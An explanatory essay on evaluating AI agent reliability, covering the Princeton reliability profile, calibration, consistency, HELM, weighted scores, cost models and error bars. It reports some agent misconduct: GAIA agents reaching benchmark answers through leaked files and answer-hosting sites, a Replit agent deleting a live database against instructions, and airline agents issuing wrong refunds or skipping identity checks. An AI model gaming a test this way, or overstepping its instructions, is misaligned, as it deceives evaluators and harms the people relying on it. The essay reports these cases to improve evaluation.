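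Even on GAIA, the best-calibrated agent might not have been much less confident than the worst, Claude 3 Haiku. The best-calibrated agent's average confidence was within three points of its 68.5% accuracy, while Claude 3 Haiku's was at most 75%, with an accuracy of 12.9%. Models were generally overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination is better evidence of progress, since an agent that always states the same confidence gets an AUROC of only 0.5. It generally improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, had an AUROC of only 0.57, while Claude 3 Haiku had 0.73. Customers' replies may help an agent notice its mistakes on the airline tasks, but a web search doesn't give that feedback.

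The Brier-based score can hide poor discrimination. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and always states 79.5% confidence would score 0.837, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.844. Haiku would also have scored 0.837 if it had stated 20.5% every time, because accuracies equally far from 50% give the same score. A high score may therefore mean only that an agent nearly always succeeds, or nearly always fails and reports low confidence.

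A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that the phrasing of a prompt can change the confidence a model states. Rabanser and colleagues defend asking the agent for its confidence on the grounds that most customers of commercial models have no practical alternative, since these customers can't see a model's internal state and often lack the labelled data needed to train a separate predictor. This supports the measure as a test of what customers can get today, but it doesn't show that models lack better information about their own mistakes.

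### What faulty tasks did to the scores

The researchers also scored models on all 50 airline tasks, which shows how much the 24 faulty ones affected the results. The table uses Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the full set, the page for the 26 sound tasks mentioned above, and Princeton's *Agent* page for o1. Predictability is the Brier-based score, and consistency uses the first formula.

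| Measure | GPT-5.2 (xhigh), all 50 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh), 26 sound | o1, all 50 | o1, 26 sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 51.6 | 67.7 | 49.6 | 72.3 |
| Predictability | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Predictability improved most, since wrong answer keys make agents look overconfident. Robustness hardly changed, because a faulty task lowers accuracy both with and without a paraphrase, so much of the effect cancels in the ratio. Consistency didn't improve for every agent, since an agent marked wrong on every run because of a wrong answer key still counts as perfectly consistent.

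In GAIA, the researchers found that agents could get at the answers in three ways. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. To prevent this, the researchers cleaned the files and paths and blocked common sites before the final tests. They also added a missing software component whose absence had made every task with an Excel file fail. Results from before these repairs reflect the quality of the scaffold as well as the models, so they aren't a sound baseline for measuring progress.

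### The overall score and why safety is separate

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.839, 0.973 and 0.844, for an average of 0.89. The weights within each group, given on Princeton University's *Methodology* page, produce the following shares of the overall score.

| Group | Measure | Share of overall score |
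|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 1/9 |
| Consistency | Kinds of action | 1/18 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1/18 |
| Consistency | Resources | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Technical faults | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Environment changes | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Paraphrases | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Brier-based score | 1/3 |
| Predictability | Calibration | None |
| Predictability | Discrimination | None |
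| Safety | Compliance with rules | None |
| Safety | Severity of harm | None |

The Brier-based score alone represents predictability because it already reflects both calibration and discrimination. Since the three groups have equal weight, this score counts three times as much as outcome consistency, so the things a user might care about are not weighted equally.

Safety has its own score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. GPT-4o reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The worst violation on a task counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity:

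safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases, with an average severity of 0.7, so its safety score was 0.55. GPT-5.5 did so in about 6% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6, and scored 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models.

Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is also an average. An agent that makes a minor mistake on 16% of tasks scores 0.96, and so does one that wipes a database on 4% of them. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent would need to see the number of severe violations. The severity ratings also depend on GPT-4o, and the researchers acknowledge that people still need to validate them.

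Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to make changes. They argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness before release. That is plausible, but they didn't run the profile on that agent. A test with a few dozen tasks could easily miss a failure that happens once in a thousand.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

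In the tracker's combined results for both tests, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. One objection is that reliability doesn't need a separate measure, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence.

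Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that harder benchmarks keep appearing as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that language model agents are on course to reach that level.

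Their own results support the objection more than this answer suggests. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. About three-quarters of the rise in reliability with accuracy comes from the Brier-based score, which tends to improve when a confident agent becomes more accurate. The reviewer on PREreview had asked for a check of whether the measures overlap, and this calculation shows that one of the three groups overlaps heavily with accuracy.

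Agents with similar accuracy can still differ in reliability. One agent with 50.3% accuracy had a reliability score of 0.80, while another with 52.8% accuracy scored 0.73. The first was better on both robustness and predictability, so a company choosing between them would have reason to look beyond accuracy. The profile is more useful for comparisons like this than for showing that reliability in general has fallen behind.

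The size of that lag depends partly on the scales. Robustness starts near 1 even for weak agents, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, had an overall reliability of 0.69. The most reliable agent had 0.87, so its gap to a perfect score was 58% smaller (0.13 instead of 0.31), and its error rate was 70% lower. By this comparison, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

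The researchers recognise some of this uncertainty. They note in the essay that a straight-line projection of the trend would bring agents to perfect reliability within three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also say they chose the measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't have picked the ones that showed the slowest progress.

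### What the profile leaves out

The changes in the robustness tests represent everyday variation and accidental faults. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude adversarial attacks, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would resist a customer who keeps trying to talk it into an improper refund. They also leave coverage out of the score. That makes sense for an agent whose failed attempts cost money or change records, but a programmer who can test ten proposed fixes would want to know the agent's coverage.

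Not everyone will want a high score on every measure. An agent that helps people brainstorm should give different ideas each time, and one that tries several approaches may cope better with obstacles than one that always follows the same steps. The researchers say users can change the weights or drop measures that don't suit their purpose. They also argue that an agent acting alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person checks.

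The evidence comes from only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the researchers expect that other scaffolds could produce quite different profiles. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy. The combined results give the 26 airline tasks as much weight as the 165 GAIA questions. If an agent with 80% accuracy always solves some kinds of task and never solves others, a different choice of 26 tasks could easily move its accuracy by eight points. Six agents have overall reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.87, too close for a test of this size to show which is most reliable.

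## How the measures differ and how to combine them

Each measure comes from changing one part of a test while the rest stays the same, so each exposes a different failure. A poor model can score well on any one measure.

| Measure | What changes | What stays the same | Failure it exposes | How a poor model can still score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | The question | Prompt and settings | Wrong answers | It has memorised the questions |
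| Calibration error | The question | Prompt and settings | Confidence that is too high or too low | It states its average accuracy every time |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | The question | Prompt and settings | Confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones | It is mostly wrong but gives its few right answers the highest confidence |
| Brier score | The question | Prompt and settings | Either fault in the confidence figures | It nearly always fails and states low confidence |
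| Abstention recall | Whether the question has an answer | Prompt and settings | Made-up answers | It declines everything |
| Robustness ratio | Wording or irrelevant details | Logic and difficulty | Dependence on wording | It is equally inaccurate on every version |
| Accuracy under attack | Text or messages chosen to cause errors | The right answer | Errors that an opponent can trigger | The attacks are few or well known |
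| Consistency (pass^k) | The run | Question, prompt and settings | Occasional errors | The questions are easy or k is small |
| Coverage (pass@k) | The run | Question, prompt and settings | Problems the model can't solve in k attempts | It guesses, and k is large |

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a test has ten problems. Model A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Model B has an 80% chance of solving each problem on every run. Both state 80% confidence with every answer. A tester then adds a distracting sentence to each problem. Model A now always solves six of those eight and never solves the other four, while Model B does as well as before.

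| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy with a distracting sentence | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Robustness ratio | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average of pass@4, pass^4, robustness ratio and 1 − Brier score | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Chance of four right answers without the sentence and four with it | 0.60 | 0.17 |

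Model A suits work that must be right every time and comes in a clean, standard form, such as a monthly total of expenses. If the ten problems represent ten kinds of work, its users can also learn which two kinds to give to someone else. Model B suits a programmer who can test each answer, because four attempts almost always include a right one. Someone who can't test the answers could take the majority answer from five runs of Model B, which is right 94% of the time even if all the wrong answers agree, but voting doesn't improve Model A's accuracy. Model B is also better for a single answer to a messy question, since it is right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for Model A.

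Although the two models have equal Brier scores, Model A could in principle reach a perfect score of zero by stating 100% confidence on the eight problems it solves and 0% on the other two. For Model B, 80% is the best figure to state unless it can detect its own slips.

### Profiles without a total

The simplest way to combine measures is to publish them side by side and let readers choose among them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) did this for 30 models. It used 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about a story or classifying film reviews, and seven kinds of measure: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 18% of the core scenarios, often from different prompts, so many published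 scores were not comparable.

HELM summarised most measures by a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model won against other models across the scenarios. It gave a separate win rate for each measure and did not add them up. A win rate lets testers compare results on very different scales, but a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 30 points. A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the test.

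The profile exposed some failures that accuracy alone would not have shown. On questions about stories, one of the most accurate models fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the text, such as typing errors. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on one set of common-sense questions but worse calibrated on another, so a tester couldn't have inferred one measure from the other.

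These models are long out of date, and HELM's software is now in maintenance mode. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* explains that the maintainers no longer have time to support research collaborations. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a later leaderboard in the same series, gives each model a mean score.

Readers can use a profile to rule out a model that is no better than another on any measure and worse on at least one. The remaining models form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Models A and B are both on it, since each beats the other on at least one measure. Adding measures usually leaves more models on the frontier, because a model stays there if it beats each of the others on at least one measure. A long profile may therefore help readers rule out almost no models.

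### What an average depends on

An average always gives a ranking, but the ranking can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the value of k. In the example, Model B leads by 0.81 to 0.80 with k = 4. It leads by 0.86 to 0.80 with k = 2 but trails by 0.75 to 0.80 with k = 8. A larger k greatly lowers Model B's pass^k but can hardly raise its pass@k, which is already close to 1.

An average, like the Princeton overall score, also lets a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on another. That is sometimes reasonable, but a company that needs the same correct total every month gains nothing from a high pass@4.

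Two frameworks from 2026 use weighted averages to allow for different uses. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) tested seven models on 975 questions and combined six measures using seven sets of weights, including sets for medical triage, legal work and small devices with little computing power. The models ranked in the same order under six of the seven sets. Under the weights for small devices, half of which went to efficiency, two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, with gaps of 0.005 and 0.001.

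The weights made little difference because several measures overlap by construction. Efficiency, for instance, combines the correctness of each answer with its length, and a wrong answer scores zero however short it is. Across models and datasets, efficiency had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy. Consistency, which here meant that three runs gave matching answers, right or wrong, had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. The correlation between consistency and efficiency was 0.87, but it fell to 0.15 once the researchers controlled for accuracy. Weighting these measures separately therefore mostly counts accuracy several times.

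HELM had the same problem, with very strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness. Liang and colleagues thought this was partly due to how they measured them. Their robustness score was worst-case accuracy after changes to the text, so a model that failed the original questions could hardly score well on it.

Local coherence overlapped least with the other measures in the 2026 framework, with no significant correlation with any of them. To score it, a small language model checked each sentence of the written reasoning for contradictions with the next. Şenol and colleagues treat the lack of correlation as evidence that the measure adds information, but random numbers would also be uncorrelated with accuracy. A response with only one sentence gets a perfect score, and Phi-2, the least accurate model, had the highest coherence. The researchers also cite a study in which scores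 from this kind of check agreed only moderately with human judgements. A new measure needs evidence that it predicts something users care about, as well as that it differs from existing measures.

Neither this framework nor the other one includes calibration among its main measures. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared accuracy, speed and memory use for seven open models with three styles of prompt. They calculated a weighted score and also looked for the combinations of model and prompt on the Pareto frontier. The highest score was 0.776, for a Gemma 4 model with 25 billion parameters. A smaller Gemma 4 model, which needs less memory, scored 0.758 with worked examples in its prompt. Someone with limited hardware could reasonably prefer the smaller model, but a ranking by the weighted score alone would not show how little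 accuracy and speed they would give up.

### Minimum thresholds and joint success

A threshold prevents a strength on one measure from making up for a weakness on another. A buyer might require a pass^4 of at least 0.75, which Model A meets and Model B doesn't. Only Model B would meet a requirement of 75% accuracy with distracting sentences, and requiring both would exclude both models. Thresholds suit failures that good results on other measures can't make up for, such as severe violations of a safety rule.

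Pass/fail thresholds don't rank the models that pass, and a small difference in score near the threshold can decide whether a model passes. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 80% and the threshold is 80%, it will fail about half of all tests by chance. A stricter rule requires the whole margin of error to lie above the threshold. Under this rule, a model that scores 80% on 100 questions doesn't pass a 75% threshold, because its margin of error is about 8 points either way. It would need the same score on about 250 questions to pass.

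A joint measure counts a success only when several things go right together, and those things have to match what the user needs. The family score in Humanity's First Exam is one example, and the last row of the table above is another. That row applies to a user who needs all eight answers to be right, and for that user Model A is more than three times as likely to succeed as Model B. For a user who needs only one right answer in each set of four, the joint chance would be 0.60 for Model A and 0.997 for Model B.

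Testers usually can't calculate a joint measure from separate scores. Multiplying Model A's pass^4 without the distraction (0.80) by its pass^4 with it (0.60) gives 0.48, but the true figure is 0.60 because the six problems it solves with the distraction are among those it solves without it. Multiplication works for Model B, whose errors are independent. Calculating a joint measure later therefore requires the results for each problem and run.

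### Expected cost in a stated use

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose putting a price on each kind of failure. The expected cost of a task is then:

expected cost = cost of running the model + price of delay × time taken + price of an error × error rate + price of abstaining × abstention rate

The price of an error is the amount of money the user would mind losing just as much as they would mind the error. The table applies this definition to Models A and B on problems without distractions. Each run costs $1, a failed job costs $100, a person can do the job for $10, and delay costs nothing.

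| Use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests identify a right answer; stop at the first success, after at most four runs | $21.60 | $1.41 |
| Four runs, all of which must be right | $24.00 | $63.04 |
| The same four-run job, but a person takes any problem the model is likely to fail | $5.20 | $10.00 |

In the third row, the user knows from experience which problems Model A fails and gives only those to a person. No problem is safe to leave to Model B, so the cheapest choice is to give the person everything. Model B is cheaper in the first row and Model A in the second, whatever a failure costs, so in those cases the buyer needs to know how the work will be done but not exactly what a failure costs.

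Often the price does matter, and it is hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson try it for medical diagnosis. They take an average malpractice payout of $500,000, assume that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit and that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, and put the rate of diagnostic errors at one in 100. The expected payout per error is:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100 = $333

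They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000. Both figures are estimates of what an error costs the doctor or insurer in court. Most patients who are harmed by a wrong diagnosis never sue, so the harm to patients could be far greater.

Since the price of an error is uncertain, they recommend calculating the best model for a range of prices. In their test on hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were cheaper overall than ordinary ones once an error cost more than one cent. When they priced delay at $10 a minute, the break-even point rose to $10 an error. Errors in many business tasks cost more than that, so they advise companies to use the most capable model available in most cases. However, they measured capability by accuracy on single answers. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a similar framework, suggests using pass^k where reliability matters and adding larger losses for serious errors,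 such as booking the wrong flight.

Thresholds and prices are closely related. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per question and is wrong 3% of the time, while another costs 11 cents and is wrong 1% of the time. A company that insists on at most 2% errors will pay 10 cents more per question to avoid two errors per 100 questions, so it is acting as if each error cost at least $5. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain conditions, every set of thresholds corresponds to some set of prices.

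The match can fail when there are only a few models to choose from. For example, three models might cost $1, $8 and $10 per job and have error rates of 10%, 6% and zero. The second is the cheapest that meets a limit of 7%, but it is not the best choice at any price per error. A price high enough to justify choosing the second model over the first also justifies paying $2 more for the third, which makes no errors.

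Expected cost is an average over many jobs, so a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million adds $100 per job, the same as a certain loss of $100. A small company that could not survive losing $1 million should also set a limit on that loss.

### What to measure first

The first step is to audit the questions, the reference answers and the software that reads the model's responses, because every later measure depends on them. Manik and Wang found that their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 questions they used. A model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 23.8%, and the best model they tested scored 69.8%.

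Şenol and colleagues found errors in the software that extracted answers. When the right option was D, it could mark a response correct because the letter appeared in a word such as "drastic". It also compared the full text of repeated responses, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as inconsistent. Before the team fixed these errors, changing the weights had altered the ranking substantially. Most of those changes disappeared afterwards, so the errors had made the choice of weights seem much more important than it was.

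Next, the tester runs each original question several times to measure accuracy, consistency and coverage. The tester then runs each variant the same number of times, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

Attacks come next, along with the rerun control, which gives the model the same number of chances to fail without an attack. If a search generates the attack, the search needs a control too. Li compared a method that learned from earlier failures with one that picked changes at random, giving both the same number of attempts. In the largest comparison, the learning method produced 14 apparent errors and the random one produced 12, and they found nearly all the same faulty prompts. Without the random control, readers could have mistaken the 14 errors for evidence that the learning method worked.

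It is better to ask for the model's confidence in every run from the start, because adding the request later would change the prompt and perhaps the answers. The tester can then check whether confidence falls when accuracy does. If Model A still states 80% confidence after the distracting sentence has cut its accuracy to 60%, its calibration error rises from zero to 20 points and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.28. Users could not have predicted this from its perfect calibration on the original problems.

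### How many runs and how many questions

More runs reduce the error from variation in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. If the ten problems in the example are a random sample from a large pool, Model A's accuracy has a standard error of about 12.6 points however many times the tester runs it. Model B's standard error is also about 12.6 points with one run per problem, but it falls to 2 points with 40 runs per problem.

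Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out a case in which the chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With K runs per question, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is:

variance with K runs = variance with one run × (1 + 2/K) ÷ 3

Two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, so after about four to six runs it is usually better to spend the money on more questions. This applies to accuracy, but estimating pass^k or pass@k takes at least k runs per question, and preferably several times as many.

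Lowering the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In the same case with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. Miller shows that this triples the variance due to the choice of questions. The total variance is then as large as for a single run at the normal temperature, and more runs cannot reduce it.

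To compare two models, testers should give both the same questions and analyse the difference on each question. If the same questions are hard for both models, much of the variation cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models with about 50% accuracy.

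| Method | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 |
| Separate scores, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Question-by-question comparison, one run | 8 |
| Question-by-question comparison, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 |

Wang found that when testers compare models question by question, variation between runs is usually larger than variation from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs is therefore especially useful for such comparisons.

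When a tester compares many models, some differences will look significant by chance. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, about eight pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair, including those the tester doesn't plan to report.

### Margins of error for grouped questions

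Repeated runs, paraphrases and translations of a question are not independent evidence, because a model that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the others. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the versions of each problem raised it to 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

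Survey statisticians summarise this loss of information as the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Humanity's First Exam has 136 families of four questions, with each question run six times, so m is 24 and each model produces 3,264 results. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 12.5, and those results would carry as much information about the model's accuracy as 261 independent ones.

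The bootstrap is a common way to get a margin of error. Software draws a new set of results at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. If questions are grouped, the software has to draw whole groups, with all their variants and runs. The method also works for pass^k, family scores and calibration errors, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

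Many published margins of error are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the standard errors from typical evaluation software were 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Even the usual formula for grouped data gives margins that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups, as *GYROval* points out.

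Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the standard formulas badly underestimate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, even when every question is independent. They offer alternatives that work better. The problem is clearest when a model answers every question correctly, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester could be sure that the model never fails.

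After n independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because a model that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing all n runs.

The runs have to be independent for the quantity being estimated. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions correctly 30 times. For those ten questions, n is 300, and the average failure rate is below about 1%. For other questions of the same kind, the tester has only ten independent cases. The model could still fail on about a quarter of those other questions, since at that rate a sample of ten would contain no failures about 5% of the time.

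### Weighting tasks by actual use

A margin of error covers only the kinds of question in the test, and no statistical method can make up for a kind of task that the test leaves out. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models for the agency in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. These models also estimate how difficult each question is.

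HELM's approach to task coverage is still useful. Liang and colleagues listed the uses and qualities they would ideally test, then chose a feasible subset and named what was missing. They noted, for example, that their core scenarios were all in English. A company can do the same for its own work, starting from a sample of real requests from its staff or customers.

Which model is better can depend on the mix of tasks. On a test with 50 algebra and 50 geometry problems, one model might get 95% of the algebra and 60% of the geometry right, for a total of 77.5%, while another gets 75% of each. If four-fifths of a company's problems are geometry, the first model will be right only 67% of the time, and the second, still at 75%, is the better choice. Reweighting the scores loses some precision, because most of the result now depends on half the questions. The 100 problems give about as much precision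 as 74 would in a test that had the right mix from the start.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason why users may meet more errors than an average suggests. He imagines a bridge with pylons at the points where a model's knowledge is sound. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would cross based on the first average but not the second.

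Similarly, a benchmark with one question per topic gives a large topic the model knows badly the same weight as a small one it knows well, which can make the score too high. This conclusion comes from a theoretical model, and scores can also be too low, as they probably are on exams built from questions that language models had failed.

Calibration helps users tell where a model is reliable, so they can use it there and avoid it elsewhere. Even a model that is too unreliable on average then becomes worth using. Gans finds that this helps most when the model isn't yet good enough to trust blindly, and that better calibration adds less once it is.

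Weights based on use can also go out of date. If people learn to avoid the two problems that Model A always fails, its accuracy on the requests it receives will rise from 80% to 100% even though the model hasn't changed. The tester would need to count the problems people no longer send it, because the higher score doesn't reflect the work of doing them by hand.
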